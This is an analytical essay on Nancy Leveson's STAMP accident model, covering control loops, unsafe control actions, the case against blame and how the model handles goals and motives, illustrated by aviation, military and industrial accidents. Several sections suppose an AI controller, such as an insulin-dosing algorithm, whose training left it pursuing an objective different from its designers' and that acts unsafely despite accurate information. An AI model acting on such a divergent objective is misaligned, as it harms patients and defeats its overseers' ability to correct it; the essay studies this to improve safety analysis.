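# Blame, intent and AI controllers with their own objectives in Leveson's STAMP accident model

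## How STAMP explains accidents

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a model of how accidents happen, developed by Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It treats a loss, such as a destroyed spacecraft or a contaminated town water supply, as a breakdown of control. A person, organisation or machine was supposed to keep a process within safe limits, and the process left those limits. Where a person made an unsafe decision, the analyst asks why it made sense at the time and looks for the answer in its context, meaning the information, tools, pressures, training and culture that shaped it. Engineers are now building AI systems that make safety-critical decisions themselves. Such a system might act unsafely with good information and under no pressure, because the action served an objective it was pursuing.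 It is not obvious whether a model that explains decisions by their context can represent such a controller, and the answer depends on the details of the model.

Leveson came to safety from computer science. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) recalls that in the first week of her first faculty job, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft called her about a torpedo project and a problem he called "software safety". She told him she knew nothing about it. By around 2000 she had become discouraged with the field because engineers' diligent safety analyses seemed to have little effect on accidents. She attributed this to techniques that dated from a simpler, analog world. She presented her alternative, STAMP, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, published in the journal *Safety Science* in 2004, and then at length in the book, which has a 2011 copyright date but is sometimes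 cited as 2012. Leveson and Thomas (2018) later wrote a practical handbook for engineers; John Thomas had been one of her students at MIT.

### An accident in which nothing broke

Engineers had long explained accidents as chains of failures. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, moisture gets into a tank and corrodes the metal, the weakened metal bursts under operating pressure, and flying fragments injure people or wreck equipment. On this view, an engineer can prevent the accident by breaking the chain, for instance by building the tank stronger than it needs to be or putting a barrier around it. This works well enough when accidents begin with a part that breaks.

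On the accepted account, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander because its software mistook sensor noise for a touchdown and cut the descent engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up. The lander had to slow down using the Martian atmosphere, a parachute and finally the engines, which the software had to shut off as soon as the lander touched the ground. Very sensitive sensors on the landing legs signalled touchdown, but they also gave off spurious signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. This noise was normal and expected, but the software requirements did not mention it. Leveson and Thomas suggest that it may have been left out because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage, and the programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor.

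No part of the lander had failed in the engineering sense, because each did what its specification required. The legs produced noise, as such legs normally do. The programmers had been told that a signal of this kind meant the lander had landed, so they wrote software that cut the engines when it received one. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, and thinks such accidents are becoming more common as designs grow more complex. More reliable parts would not have prevented it, because the software would still have cut the engines.

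From cases like this, Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property, one that belongs to a whole system and has no meaning for its individual parts. An engineer can take a valve out of a plant and measure its reliability, the probability that it will keep meeting its specification, but can't judge whether it is safe without knowing which plant it is in and what the other components are doing. In her example, a gun is as reliable in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert, but much less safe in the mall. The safety of a command also depends on its context, since "Shut down the engines" was the right command for a lander on the ground but a fatal one 40 metres above it.

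If safety arises from interactions, engineers have to protect it by limiting those interactions. STAMP therefore starts from constraints, whereas older models start from events. A safety constraint is a limit on the system's behaviour that must hold to prevent losses. One constraint on the lander was that the descent engines must stay on until the spacecraft reaches the surface. In STAMP, an accident means that the controls did not enforce some constraint, and the investigator has to find out why.

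### The control loop

Enforcement happens through control loops. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a machine, issues a control action. An actuator, such as a motor or a valve, carries out the action, which changes the controlled process. Sensors measure the result and send it back to the controller as feedback, which the controller uses to choose its next action. In the lander, the descent software was the controller, the engine commands were its control actions, and the descent was the controlled process. The leg sensors supplied part of the feedback.

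A controller's response to feedback depends on its process model and its control algorithm. The process model represents the current state of the process, how its variables relate to one another, and how the state can change. A thermostat's process model holds little more than the room temperature and the dial setting, whereas controlling air traffic takes a model with many variables. The control algorithm is the procedure that uses the process model to determine actions. In a machine, the process model consists of stored values and rules. Leveson and Thomas note that in people, the process model is usually called a mental model, and the control algorithm is usually called operating procedures or decision rules.

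This separation makes the lander accident easy to diagnose. The control algorithm, which cut the engines after touchdown, was sound, but the process model wrongly had the spacecraft on the ground. Leveson holds that incorrect process models can usually explain component interaction accidents, and she gives the further example of the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, who left the mooring believing the car deck doors were shut. In both examples, which she chose herself, the controller would have acted safely with a true picture of the situation. An AI system that acted unsafely because of the goal it was pursuing would not fit this pattern, since its picture of the situation could be accurate.

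Leveson also takes from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby four conditions for controlling any process. The controller must have a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe its state. In STAMP, the goal is the set of safety constraints that the controller has to enforce.

Real systems stack many control loops. Air traffic control instructs a flight crew, the crew sets the aircraft's automation, and the automation works the brakes, with feedback returning at each step. The crew is therefore both a controller and a controlled process. Leveson extends the stack upwards through company management and regulators to the legislature, with one branch for designing the system and another for operating it, and calls the whole hierarchy the safety control structure. The upper levels belong in the explanation of an accident as much as the lower ones do. The accident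 reports on the Mars Polar Lander listed as one factor a poor transition from management by "oversight" to management by "insight", a shift from prescribing how people do the work towards setting objectives and leaving the details to them. The explanation of the crash therefore includes a noisy sensor, an omission in the software requirements, and the way managers supervised the project.

In a diagram of such a structure, an arrow from one controller to another means only that a channel for instructions exists. Leveson and Thomas warn against reading the diagram as a chain of command in which everybody obeys. The subordinate may not receive an instruction or may ignore it, and sometimes ought to ignore it, as when a pilot would endanger the flight by following an air traffic instruction. The diagram can therefore in principle represent an AI system that disobeys, but explaining why it disobeys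 is harder.

### Four kinds of unsafe control action

An unsafe control action is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a hazard in a given context. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are unfavourable enough. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action and illustrate them with an airliner's automatic wheel-brake controller.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example from the automatic brakes |
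|---|---|
| The controller does not give an action that safety requires | No braking after landing, although the crew has armed the system |
| The controller gives an action that creates a hazard | Braking during a normal takeoff |
| The controller gives the action too early, too late or out of order | Braking that begins too long after touchdown |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | Braking that ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

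Every entry must state the context that makes the action unsafe, because designers would never include an action that was unsafe in all circumstances. Braking, for example, is unsafe only in some situations. The lander's shutdown command counts as an action given too early, though one could also describe it as engine thrust that stopped too soon. This overlap does no harm, because the analyst needs only one of the descriptions to catch the problem.

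Leveson and Thomas call the list of ways a control action can be unsafe "provably complete". A controller either acts or does not, and if it acts, the fault must lie in the action itself, its timing or its duration. The list does not cover why the controller behaved that way. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to write down the real situation ("during a normal takeoff") and to leave the controller's mistaken belief for the later step where they look for causes. An AI system that cut the engines deliberately would therefore produce the same entry in the table as one that cut them because it misread a sensor.

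STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method for finding unsafe control actions and their possible causes before a loss, ideally while engineers can still change the design cheaply. CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) is the method for working out, after a loss, why the control structure did not prevent it.

### Blame, intent, motive and objective

Explaining why someone acted involves four terms that people tend to use interchangeably in ordinary speech. An example from Leveson distinguishes two of them and can be extended to the others. Someone drives too fast in a snowstorm and slides into a telephone pole. The driver's objective, the end state toward which the actions were directed, was to get home quickly. Leveson calls this the "goal". The driver's motive, the reason for choosing that end state, was that guests were coming to dinner and the food was not ready.

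To intend an outcome is to bring it about on purpose, not by mistake or as a side effect. The driver intended to go fast but not to hit the pole. Blame is a moral or legal judgement that someone is at fault, and it can fall on a person who intended no harm. An insurer might blame the driver, while the driver might blame whoever should have cleared the road. Leveson keeps blame out of the analysis because she thinks it gets in the way of learning from accidents.

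Small changes to the story can alter some of the four and leave others the same. If the driver had been hurrying to a sick child, the objective would be the same, the motive different, and most people would blame the driver less. If the driver had aimed at the pole to collect the insurance money, the crash would be intended and the objective would be a wrecked car. The speed, the snow and the damage to the pole could be identical in all three versions, so a record of the physical events would not show which one had happened.

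An analyst can record a machine's objective without taking a view on its motive, its intent or whether it is to blame. A thermostat's objective is the temperature on its dial, but nobody thinks it has a motive for keeping the room at 20 degrees or blames it when the room is cold. Similarly, an analyst can ask what end state an AI system's actions tend toward without deciding whether it has intentions in any sense a court would recognise.

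### When an AI system is a controller

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three systems that use machine learning. They define a controller as an algorithm, person or organisation that can make decisions or perform actions to control something, so an AI system counts as one without any change to the theory. From these case studies they conclude that the key concepts and steps of STPA apply to AI, with adaptations for the models' opacity, autonomy and complex outputs.

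Not every AI system in a safety-critical setting is a controller in the full sense. A team in the Netherlands is designing an algorithm that predicts which premature babies are likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The algorithm alerts clinicians, but a clinician decides what to do and is therefore the controller. Leveson cautioned in 2004, however, that software which only advises still controls the process indirectly and can contribute to an accident. In Canada, researchers are developing an algorithm for the artificial pancreas, a device that automatically injects insulin for people with diabetes. The algorithm is meant to set each patient's doses with no human in the loop. That makes it an AI controller, an AI system that chooses and issues control actions itself. The insulin doses are its control actions, the patient's blood sugar is the process it controls, and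 glucose readings are its feedback.

The insulin system that Rismani and colleagues studied was still in development. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score on a measure its designers chose. If the system delivered a dangerous overdose, the glucose sensor may have drifted. The accident would then resemble the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, where a sound procedure acted on false information. Or the readings may have been correct, and training may have left the algorithm with a different objective from the one its designers believed it had. This would be a divergent objective, meaning one that differs from the objective the controller was given or was believed to have. An analyst who checked the control loop for bad information would find the drifting sensor fairly quickly, but in the second case would find nothing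 wrong with the sensor, the readings or the process model.

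## Why Leveson rejects blame and human error as causes

STAMP analysts examine the context of a decision because Leveson distrusts explanations that stop at an individual. In the second chapter of *Engineering a Safer World*, she replaces the assumptions behind conventional safety engineering one by one. Two of them concern people. The first is that operator error causes most accidents, so rewarding safe behaviour and punishing unsafe behaviour will prevent them. The second is that investigators must assign blame to learn from an accident. She gives several reasons for rejecting both, based on different kinds of evidence, so one could be wrong without undermining the others.

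### The case against blame

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was after learning its outcome. Leveson's account of it comes from Sidney Dekker, a human factors researcher. Investigators who know the outcome reason backwards to a plausible cause, overestimate how easily anyone could have foreseen the accident, and assume that a bad result must have come from a bad decision. Dekker's remedy is to ask why an action made sense at the time, which is the question at the centre of STAMP.

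In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) applies this to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators restarting a reactor added heat when it was already too hot and did not respond to alarms, which looks bad in hindsight. But nobody had trained them to start up the plant, and they expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Like the plant's designers, they also believed that the liquid used to warm the reactor could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them.

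Leveson also rejects blame and human error as causes because investigators tend to stop at a convenient place. They could always trace the chain of events further back, and no rule says where to stop. Some stop at an event because it looks familiar or breaks a standard, and others because it doesn't embarrass anyone important. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher whose work underlies much of the chapter, observed that it is hard to continue the trace "through" a human being, so investigators often stop at the operator's action.

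Blaming human error can leave a hazard in place, as happened with the DC-10 airliner. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged control cables, but the pilot managed to land. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and made only a fix to stop handlers forcing it, even though an improperly closed door could look properly closed from outside. Almost two years later another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, and 346 people died. The US aviation regulator did not order changes that removed the hazard until after this second accident.

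The chosen cause also depends on who is choosing. Leveson cites studies in which senior people tended to blame workers for accidents, while people lower in the hierarchy blamed the organisation. Workers who were happy in their jobs pointed to personal causes more often than unhappy ones did. Investigators attribute near misses mainly to technical problems, but more often blame operator error when similar events end in a loss. Whether an event ends in a loss can depend on luck, so luck can affect which cause accident statistics record.

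Rule-breaking before an accident is weak evidence of the cause, because people also break rules in work that goes well. Researchers have repeatedly found operators modifying their instructions, even in nuclear power plants, usually as a sensible response to workload and time constraints. Rasmussen distinguished the written procedure from the effective procedure that people actually use. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always find a gap between the two, and Leveson thinks this helps explain the common claim that 70 to 80 percent of aircraft accidents are due to pilot error. Following the rules does not guarantee safety either. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, one of the operators' major mistakes was to follow the procedures their employer had given them.

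Finally, people who expect punishment say less, so blame can hide what happened. Leveson offers no data for this in her discussion of blame, though one of her cases is relevant. She accepts that lawyers and insurers have reasons to establish fault. Blame "is for the courts", according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of slides for a course on her methods.

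### Behaviour as a product of the environment

Leveson replaces the assumption about operators with "Operator behavior is a product of the environment in which it occurs." To reduce errors, engineers should therefore change the environment. She replaces the assumption about learning with the slogan "Blame is the enemy of safety".

Leveson's clearest example comes from American railways. Between 1888 and 1894, accidents while coupling railway cars killed 16,000 workers and crippled 170,000. Managers blamed carelessness and said they could only tell workers to be more careful. In 1893 Congress required automatic couplers, so that workers no longer had to step between the cars, and by 1896 the death rate had dropped by 35 percent. The US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966 and likewise blamed pilots for most of the accidents. Few people listened to engineers who argued for designing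 safety into the aircraft until the Air Force began to develop intercontinental missiles, which had no pilots to blame for their repeated explosions.

Rasmussen explained how an environment can produce an accident without anyone making an obviously bad decision. People adapt to local pressure to save time and money, and each adaptation looks reasonable to the person making it. Together, these adaptations move the organisation towards the limit of safe operation, where some ordinary variation in behaviour sets off the accident. Leveson interprets the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, this way. The company and the Indian government blamed a worker who had washed out some pipes without a safety disc in place. The maintenance department was responsible for inserting the disc, but its work sheet did not mention the task. To save money, managers had also turned off the refrigeration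 that kept the chemical stable and abolished the post of the supervisor who should have overseen the washing. Leveson concludes that if the worker had not triggered the accident, something else would have.

### The Cali crash

In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed in mountains near Cali, Colombia. The crew had asked to fly an approach that used a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart identified by the letter R. A pilot typed R into the flight management system, the computer that helps the crew navigate. The computer used R for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards high ground. The pilot would have had to type all four letters of Rozo to select it.

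Nobody disputes these events, but Leveson lists seven explanations for the wrong entry. The pilot did not check how the change affected the flight path, and the crew skipped the usual cross-check. The chart and the computer used different identifiers, and the computer did not warn that its first suggestion was not the nearest beacon. The airline had not trained its pilots to expect duplicate identifiers. Jeppesen Sanderson, which supplied both the charts and the navigation data, had not told airlines that the two differed, and no international standard required them to match. All seven explanations could be true, and each suggests a different remedy.

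The official report named four causes, all of them failings of the crew. The fourth was that the crew did not go back to basic radio navigation when using the computer became confusing and took too much work. Leveson suggests it would have been more useful to name the computer that confused and overloaded them. The report listed the computer's logic and the mismatched names only as "contributory factors".

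A US appeals court rejected the report's conclusions, and American Airlines sued Jeppesen and Honeywell, which had made part of the automated system. A jury found that the two companies had produced a defective product, and assigned 75 percent of the responsibility to American, 17 percent to Jeppesen and 8 percent to Honeywell. Leveson calls the split arbitrary and useless for prevention, and an engineer could probably do little with the figure of 17 percent. But she also credits the jury with rejecting an oversimplified idea of cause. The safety investigation had blamed only the crew, and the software's makers were held partly responsible only through a dispute over liability. This is hard to reconcile with her claim that assigning blame contributes nothing to learning.

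### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The F-15 pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi helicopters. Controllers on a radar plane knew the Black Hawks were in the area but did not warn the pilots.

In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey cite an Air Force official who counted more than 130 mistakes behind the shootdown, but they look for the conditions that made such mistakes likely. Nearly everyone involved had told the F-15 pilots that there would be no friendly helicopters in the zone. The Army's training photographs showed Black Hawks from the ground and without the external fuel tanks that made these two resemble Iraqi helicopters. Leveson adds in her book that an F-16 squadron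 across the street did have the helicopters' schedule, but only because its staff officers had gone to collect it.

The Black Hawks were also on a different radio frequency from the fighters. The official report didn't explain why, which made the dead pilots look partly at fault. The operation's commander had made an exception for them as a safety measure because their radios lacked the fighters' anti-jamming technology, but nobody had adjusted the F-15 pilots' procedures to match.

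The search for culprits produced no convictions. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, reports that 14 officers were investigated and one was court-martialed. The defendant was Captain Jim Wang, who supervised controllers on the radar plane. The lead prosecutor told the jury that Wang would do "whatever it takes" to promote his self-interest, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Radar Officer Acquitted in Downing of 2 Copters* (1995). His lawyer replied that the Air Force was making him a scapegoat for the failure of its whole control system, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Force Captain Free Of Friendly Fire Charges*. The jury acquitted him. The two F-15 pilots received letters of reprimand, and the Air Force chief of staff later barred them from aviation service for three years.

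The case gives some support to the claim that blame silences witnesses. The task force commander first opened a safety investigation, which promises witnesses confidentiality because often only they know what happened. GAO found that the Secretary of Defense ordered a different kind of investigation later that day, one that could make more information public but also gathered evidence for litigation and discipline. Leveson and colleagues warn that the negligent homicide charges against the F-15 pilots probably influenced their accounts. However, nobody can know what the pilots would have said in confidence, and the public proceedings also revealed facts. Joan Piper, whose daughter died in the shootdown, learned of the radio exception by attending the hearings and the trial. Leveson writes that the exception was missing from the official accident report, the GAO review and a book-length study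 by the scholar Scott Snook.

### Accountability without blame

Professional investigators now generally accept much of Leveson's position. Young, in *The role of human factors in transport accident investigation*, treats human errors as the starting point of an investigation and says the major transport investigators do the same. In *New blueprint for healthcare investigators could save lives*, an announcement from HSSIB, England's national patient safety investigator, a study's lead author calls "blame and retrain" "old news". The harder dispute is over how much individual responsibility should remain.

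In 2009 the physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that hospitals needed to balance "no blame" with accountability. Hand washing was one of their main examples. They wanted hospitals to make it easy for staff to clean their hands, train and remind them, and then penalise those who still habitually failed to do so. They accept most of what Leveson wants, since the hospital has to fix the environment first. Unlike Leveson, they treat the remaining failures as choices for which the clinician should answer.

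Leveson has a partial reply, because she rejects blame but keeps accountability. Her 2026 paper assigns responsibility, authority and accountability to every controller as standard management controls, and feedback provides at least part of the accountability. Her book's analysis of the shootdown goes further. It lists disciplinary action among the controls meant to prevent friendly fire, and inadequate enforcement of discipline among the flaws. Punishment can therefore be one control among others in her model, though she doubts that it reduces errors for long if the environment stays the same. This would not satisfy everyone who demands accountability. After Wang's acquittal, one victim's widow told the Los Angeles Times that "not one person" had been held accountable. The Secretary of Defense insisted that many officers had been, but he meant that their careers had been damaged, and many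 of the relatives wanted prison sentences.

Investigators who are anxious to avoid blame may also avoid describing what people did. Sherratt and colleagues (2023) wrote a paper on the unintended consequences of "no blame ideology" for incident investigation in US construction. The official investigation of the shootdown had such omissions, although it was not a no-blame exercise. GAO found that the investigators concentrated on command and control. In their report, they did not discuss the F-15 pilots' duty to report unknown aircraft to a commander's representative on the radar plane, who had the authority to stop the attack. They also left out poor discipline among F-15 pilots and the pilots' haste to fire. STAMP does not require such omissions, and Leveson and colleagues state that the lead pilot neither reported to the representative nor made a second pass to check what he had seen.

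A systemic analysis might also just shift the blame from pilots to managers. *The no-blame approach* (Branford, 2009) studies blame in systemic accident analyses. Leveson's method guards against this shift by having analysts ask the same questions at every level. MIT OpenCourseWare's slides apply it to a Comair flight that took off from the wrong runway, which was too short, at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The pilots were tired and had an inaccurate airport chart. The airline was in bankruptcy and had not passed on a notice about changes at the airport. The air traffic controller was short of sleep and doing two jobs, and the officials who had limited overtime were under budget constraints. The managers get the same consideration as the pilots, but because the analysis explains every decision by the decision-maker's circumstances, it never identifies anyone who simply had a different objective.

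### The premise that depends on what the controller wants

Leveson's points about hindsight and routine rule-breaking are partly about fairness, because it is unfair to condemn people for missing what became obvious only later, or for doing what their colleagues do every day. They are also about learning from accidents, as are the points about where investigators stop, who they work for and what witnesses will tell them. None of these points depends on why the controller acted as it did, so they would also hold for an AI controller with a divergent objective. If the insulin algorithm had such an objective, investigators of an overdose could still exaggerate how visible the warning signs had been, or stop at the algorithm and never reach the company that trained it. People already disagree about where to stop when an AI system is involved. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran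 and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit over an insurer's algorithm in which the candidates for blame include the engineers, the company, its case managers and the AI system itself.

The claim that behaviour is a product of the environment is different, because it is about what causes behaviour. Leveson writes in the text of the chapter that operator *behaviour* is a product of the environment, but in her summary table she says this only of operator *error*. She also says that the environment always *influences* behaviour, which hardly anyone would deny. Only the first and strongest version implies that a full description of the environment explains the action.

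The strong version is plausible for people because of a further assumption about what they want. Leveson writes that most people are not malicious and are doing their best with the information they have. The MIT slides include this as a working rule: "Assume nobody comes to work to do a bad job." If the controller wants what the organisation wants, its unsafe action probably came from bad information, poor tools or pressure, so the analyst knows to look for those. This inference fails if the controller has a different objective, because it could then act unsafely even with good information, good tools and no pressure. The usual remedies could fail too, since better displays and more accurate feedback might only help the controller achieve its own objective.

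The F-15 pilots are a borderline case among people, because their own aims may have been part of the cause. Their mistaken belief that the helicopters were Iraqi explains why they were willing to fire, but not why they were in such a hurry. Officials told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat and that the rules were there to slow such encounters down. Leveson and colleagues report that the task force's commander partly attributed the urgency to the F-16s that would soon enter the zone, whose pilots might then have got the credit for downing an enemy aircraft.

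Leveson could fairly answer that rivalry between squadrons is also part of the environment, and that commanders could have done something about it. But this widens "environment" to include whatever shaped the pilots' aims, which makes it harder for the claim to be false and less useful to an investigator deciding where to look. For an AI controller, the environment in this wide sense would include its training, which may have ended long before the accident and which nobody can undo by improving the controller's present surroundings. Leveson does leave room for such aims, since she lists the decision-maker's objectives in the same chapter among the things an analyst should use to model behaviour.

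## What Leveson says about goals, motives and intentions

Leveson argues against blame, but STAMP still leaves some room for what people want. In the second chapter of *Engineering a Safer World*, she warns that investigators cannot observe goals and motives, yet a few pages later she makes examining them a requirement for her model. She also asks analysts to identify the values behind a decision, but the outline of her accident analysis method has no heading for them. Separating her doubts about evidence from her assumptions about people makes these passages easier to reconcile.

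### What an investigator cannot observe

Leveson's distinction between goals and motives is less sharp than it looks. In her snowstorm example, the driver's motive for hurrying home was to have dinner ready on time, but having dinner ready on time is also an end state. If an analyst asks why the driver wanted that, the motive becomes another goal, and the answer is the motive for it.

She takes a second example from the psychologist Jacques Leplat, in which an operator sweeps the floor. The operator may be sweeping because the floor is dirty, because the supervisor is present, or because the operator's machine has broken down and the operator has to find other work. An investigator could confirm all three facts without learning which of them made the operator sweep. The reason could matter for safety. An operator who sweeps because the floor is dirty will probably sweep on the night shift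 too, but one who does it for the supervisor may stop when the supervisor goes home.

Asking the operator might not settle the question. Leveson points out that people may not know their own goals, or may be under pressure to reinterpret what they did. Investigators' own mental models and goals can also affect their explanations. She concludes that any explanation based on goals or motives depends on assumptions that an investigator cannot directly observe or measure.

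Nobody can directly observe a controller's objectives, which is a good reason for caution but not for leaving them out. The same is true of beliefs, and STAMP relies on those heavily. Leveson recommends showing each human controller's process model at every important event that person took part in. Analysts have to infer the beliefs in that model from evidence such as what the displays showed and what colleagues had said. Similar evidence exists for objectives, including pay schemes and past conduct.

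Leveson's own book contains an inference of this kind, from an incentive to a motive. A study from NASA's aviation safety reporting system covered nine years of helicopter incidents and accidents. By far the largest category was failure to follow federal aviation regulations. The study concluded that the category's size might reflect reporters' wish for immunity for violations rather than how common violations were.

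### Where the model needs goals

Leveson argues that human work is usually a continuous process of control, and that picking out one decision as the error is often artificial. In her example, a helmsman steering a boat sees another ship ahead, turns left to avoid it, and then keeps adjusting for wind, current and waves. The other ship may also change course, so the original turn is no longer safe.

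To understand behaviour like this, she follows Rasmussen and other researchers in modelling the decision-maker's objectives, the boundaries of acceptable performance, the constraints of the environment, and how people adapt. The environment is therefore only part of the explanation. An observer who did not know where the helmsman was trying to go would struggle to tell a correction from a mistake.

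At the end of the chapter, Leveson says a new accident model must examine "the possible goals and motives behind human behavior" as well as the contextual factors that influenced it. She also wants analysts to keep the facts of an accident separate from their interpretation. Together these requirements suggest that analysts can respect her warning about evidence by recording a goal as an interpretation and listing the alternatives. In Leplat's example, an analyst could record as fact that the operator swept the floor, and record the three possible motives as interpretations.

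### The working rule of CAST

In chapter 11, on analysing accidents with CAST, Leveson says that for every flawed decision the analyst should consider at least the information the decision-maker had or lacked, the context, any flaws in the decision-maker's process model, and the "value structures" underlying the decision. She does not define value structures there. Her outline for describing each controller has headings for its responsibilities, its context and the reasons for its flawed actions. Those reasons include faults in the control algorithm, the process model, coordination and feedback, but not values.

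She then advises analysts to start by assuming that most people have good intentions and do not cause accidents on purpose, and then to ask why the behaviour made sense to the people involved. To answer that question, the analyst needs some objective in mind, since an action makes sense only in relation to what someone is trying to achieve. By default, the analyst assumes that the person was trying to do the job properly. CAST therefore uses an objective for each human controller, but analysts rarely have to write it down because they assume it is much the same for everyone.

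The rule also combines two claims, that people don't want to cause accidents and that they want what the organisation wants. The first can be true when the second is false, because somebody who doesn't want an accident may still put first a bonus, a quiet shift or, as may have happened in the Black Hawk shootdown, credit for downing an enemy aircraft. Strictly speaking, the rule sets aside only people who cause accidents on purpose, but an analyst in a hurry could easily take it to set aside everybody with aims of their own.

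Leveson demonstrates the method on Citichem, a fictional chemical plant from a scenario written to train investigators. Water, probably from a recent rainstorm, gets into a tank that will hold a chemical that reacts violently with water. The reaction releases a cloud of toxic gas that kills more than 400 people. Before the accident, a worker found some water in the tank. The maintenance manager told him to dry the tank, but apparently accepted that the water was condensation and did not look for a leak.

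Leveson asks why a long-serving manager who had always been safety conscious did not investigate further. She finds that he was under extreme time pressure and short of staff, and that nobody at the plant seemed to be responsible for such investigations. She uses his record as evidence of his priorities before turning to his circumstances. This is a sensible way to handle an objective, although the method does not formally require it.

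The analysis lists the plant manager's belief that the risks were "acceptable, considering the benefits" among the flaws in his process model. He did not know about the water or about a missing level indicator on the spare tank. But whether a risk is acceptable also depends on how much someone values production compared with other people's lives, and better information might not change that. By listing the whole belief as a flaw in the process model, the analysis treats what may have been partly a difference in values as a factual mistake.

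Leveson says that if a person turns out to have been truly incompetent, which she thinks is unusual, the analyst should ask why the organisation hired them and kept them in the job. She gives no such instruction there for a person who turns out to have had different aims, but the same step would work. The analyst could ask who put this controller in charge and what they knew about its aims.

### Stringfellow's factors

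To help analysts explore the context, Leveson lists nine factors suggested by Margaret Stringfellow, one of her doctoral students.

| Factor | What the analyst considers |
|---|---|
| History | Experience, education, cultural norms and patterns of behaviour |
| Resources | Staff, money and time |
| Tools and interfaces | The quality and design of displays, controls, checklists and risk assessments |
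| Training | How good, how frequent and how available it was |
| Human cognition | Whether the task suits the person, and the person's tolerance of risk |
| Pressures | Deadlines, production targets, incentives, pay and politics |
| Safety culture | Values and expectations about matters such as incident reports and workarounds |
| Communication | Whether its form, style or content affected behaviour |
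| Human physiology | Conditions such as intoxication and lack of sleep |

Several of these factors relate to what a controller wants. Incentives and pay can change people's aims, and risk tolerance affects what they will do to achieve them. But none of the nine is the aim itself, so an analyst could work through the whole list without asking what the controller was trying to achieve.

The way Stringfellow made the list may explain the gap. In *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors*, Stringfellow (2010) describes starting from accident reports and analyses in aviation, energy, manufacturing and medicine. She picked out each inadequate control action, highlighted the words that explained it, and grouped these explanations until she needed no new categories. The list could therefore contain only the kinds of explanation that investigators had written down.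 If investigators had generally assumed good intentions, they would have had little reason to discuss what people wanted.

Some goals are discussed under other headings. Stringfellow writes that some younger pilots at Korean Air Lines thought being polite to older captains was more important than telling them about safety problems. This is a matter of which goal comes first, but she discusses it under culture. Treating it as culture seems to have done no harm, since she reports that training taught the pilots a new way of communicating and that the airline went on to have a good safety record.

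Objectives are much more prominent elsewhere in the thesis. Before introducing the nine factors, Stringfellow lists what a controller needs to control a process adequately. The first item is an adequate "control goal", the purpose or set point the controller is trying to achieve. The goal may come from a boss or a mission statement, or the controller may choose it from several possibilities. Her classification of individual errors also starts with inadequate goals. A controller may not know about a goal that is required for safety, may rank its goals wrongly, or may have a goal that violates a safety constraint when achieved.

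She gives the example of hospitals that tried to become more cost-effective by taking on more patients. They overloaded their operating schedules without adding the resources to treat the extra patients, which put patients at greater risk of harm and so made care more expensive. The hospitals could have made this mistake even with an accurate count of their patients and staff. The same classification would fit an insulin algorithm with a divergent objective, because achieving that objective would violate the constraint against overdoses.

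Stringfellow found that the classification was of limited use for predicting problems in organisations that had not yet had an accident, so she created the list of nine factors. Leveson recommends the nine factors to analysts in her chapter on CAST, but the list leaves out the entry for inadequate goals.

Stringfellow also advises practitioners not to decide which of a controller's needs went unmet in each error, because "we cannot read minds". An operator may have followed a sound procedure while holding a false belief, or a bad procedure while holding a true one. The evidence may not show which, and she thinks knowing would not help explain the action.

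Stringfellow's main example is a surveillance drone that crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, in 2006. The US aviation regulator had waived its normal standards to let the drone fly. To illustrate her theory, Stringfellow lists five requirements that were not met when the regulator granted the waiver, including an adequate model of the process and an adequate control algorithm. An adequate goal is not on the list. Yet such waivers were meant for flights whose benefits, such as national security, officials thought outweighed the risks. Another analyst could reasonably have concluded that the regulator had ranked its goals wrongly.

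In that case the label might make little practical difference, because under either label the regulator should have demanded better evidence that the drone was safe. The label could matter much more for an AI controller with a divergent objective, because better information would not correct that objective.

### How the emphasis changed after 2004

Leveson made her firmest statement on this point early, in 2004, when she wrote that effective approaches to the human role in safety "must look at the goals and motives behind human behavior". In the same paper, she quotes the systems theorist Ralph Miles Jr., who said that every technical system has a social system above it that provides its purpose, goals and decision criteria. She adds that nobody can completely understand accidents without understanding these. In the paper's discussion of human error, she does not warn that goals and motives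 are hard to observe.

The book kept the requirement but added the warning. It also changed the wording to "possible" goals and motives, which makes the requirement easier to reconcile with the lack of direct evidence.

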